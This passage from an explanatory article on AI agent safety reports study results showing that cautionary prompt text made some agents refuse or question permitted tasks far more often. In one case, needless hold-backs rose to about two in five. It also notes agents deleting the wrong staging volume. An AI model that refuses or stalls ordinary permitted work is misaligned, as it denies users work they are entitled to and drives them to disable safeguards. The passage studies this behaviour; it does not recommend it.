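Permissions don't separate the deletions an engineer wants from the unwanted ones when both are allowed, though. Credentials limited to staging protect the production database, but they don't stop the agent from deleting the wrong staging volume if there are two, and an agent whose job is to clean up needs some power to delete. Permissions that are too narrow are also risky, because a user who keeps running into them may give the agent full access to get the work done.

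### Too much caution

Abstention also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues measured some of them by adding a paragraph to the agents' instructions. The strong version of this paragraph told agents to check that a request was clear and achievable before acting, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. The baseline figures here differ slightly from those above because of how Liu and colleagues averaged the results.

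| Model | Added text | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both | Held back needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
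| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The paragraph greatly improved the two models that rarely refused or questioned tasks. It made Opus 4.7 worse overall, because Opus was already cautious and began to refuse or question two in five of the tasks it should simply have done.

The ratio of needless to useful stops would be higher in ordinary use, where most requests are fine. If 5 requests in 100 called for abstention and the rates above carried over, the paragraph would make Gemini 3 Flash hold back correctly about 1.6 more times per 100 requests and needlessly about 5.8 more times, or roughly four needless stops for each useful one. For Opus 4.7, the ratio would be about thirty to one. Asking thirty needless two-minute questions is worthwhile if it saves a database that would take 1,000 minutes to rebuild, but not if it only prevents a badly named report.

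Users who find an agent too cautious can also switch its safeguards off. If a safeguard would stop 90% of harmful deletions but half of users disable it because it interrupts them too often, it prevents 45% of the harm, assuming those users face the same risks as everyone else. A safeguard that would stop only 60%, but that nine in ten users keep, prevents 54%. Developers can give users less reason to disable safeguards by requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions and letting the agent take other actions without asking, as long as it reports what it assumed.
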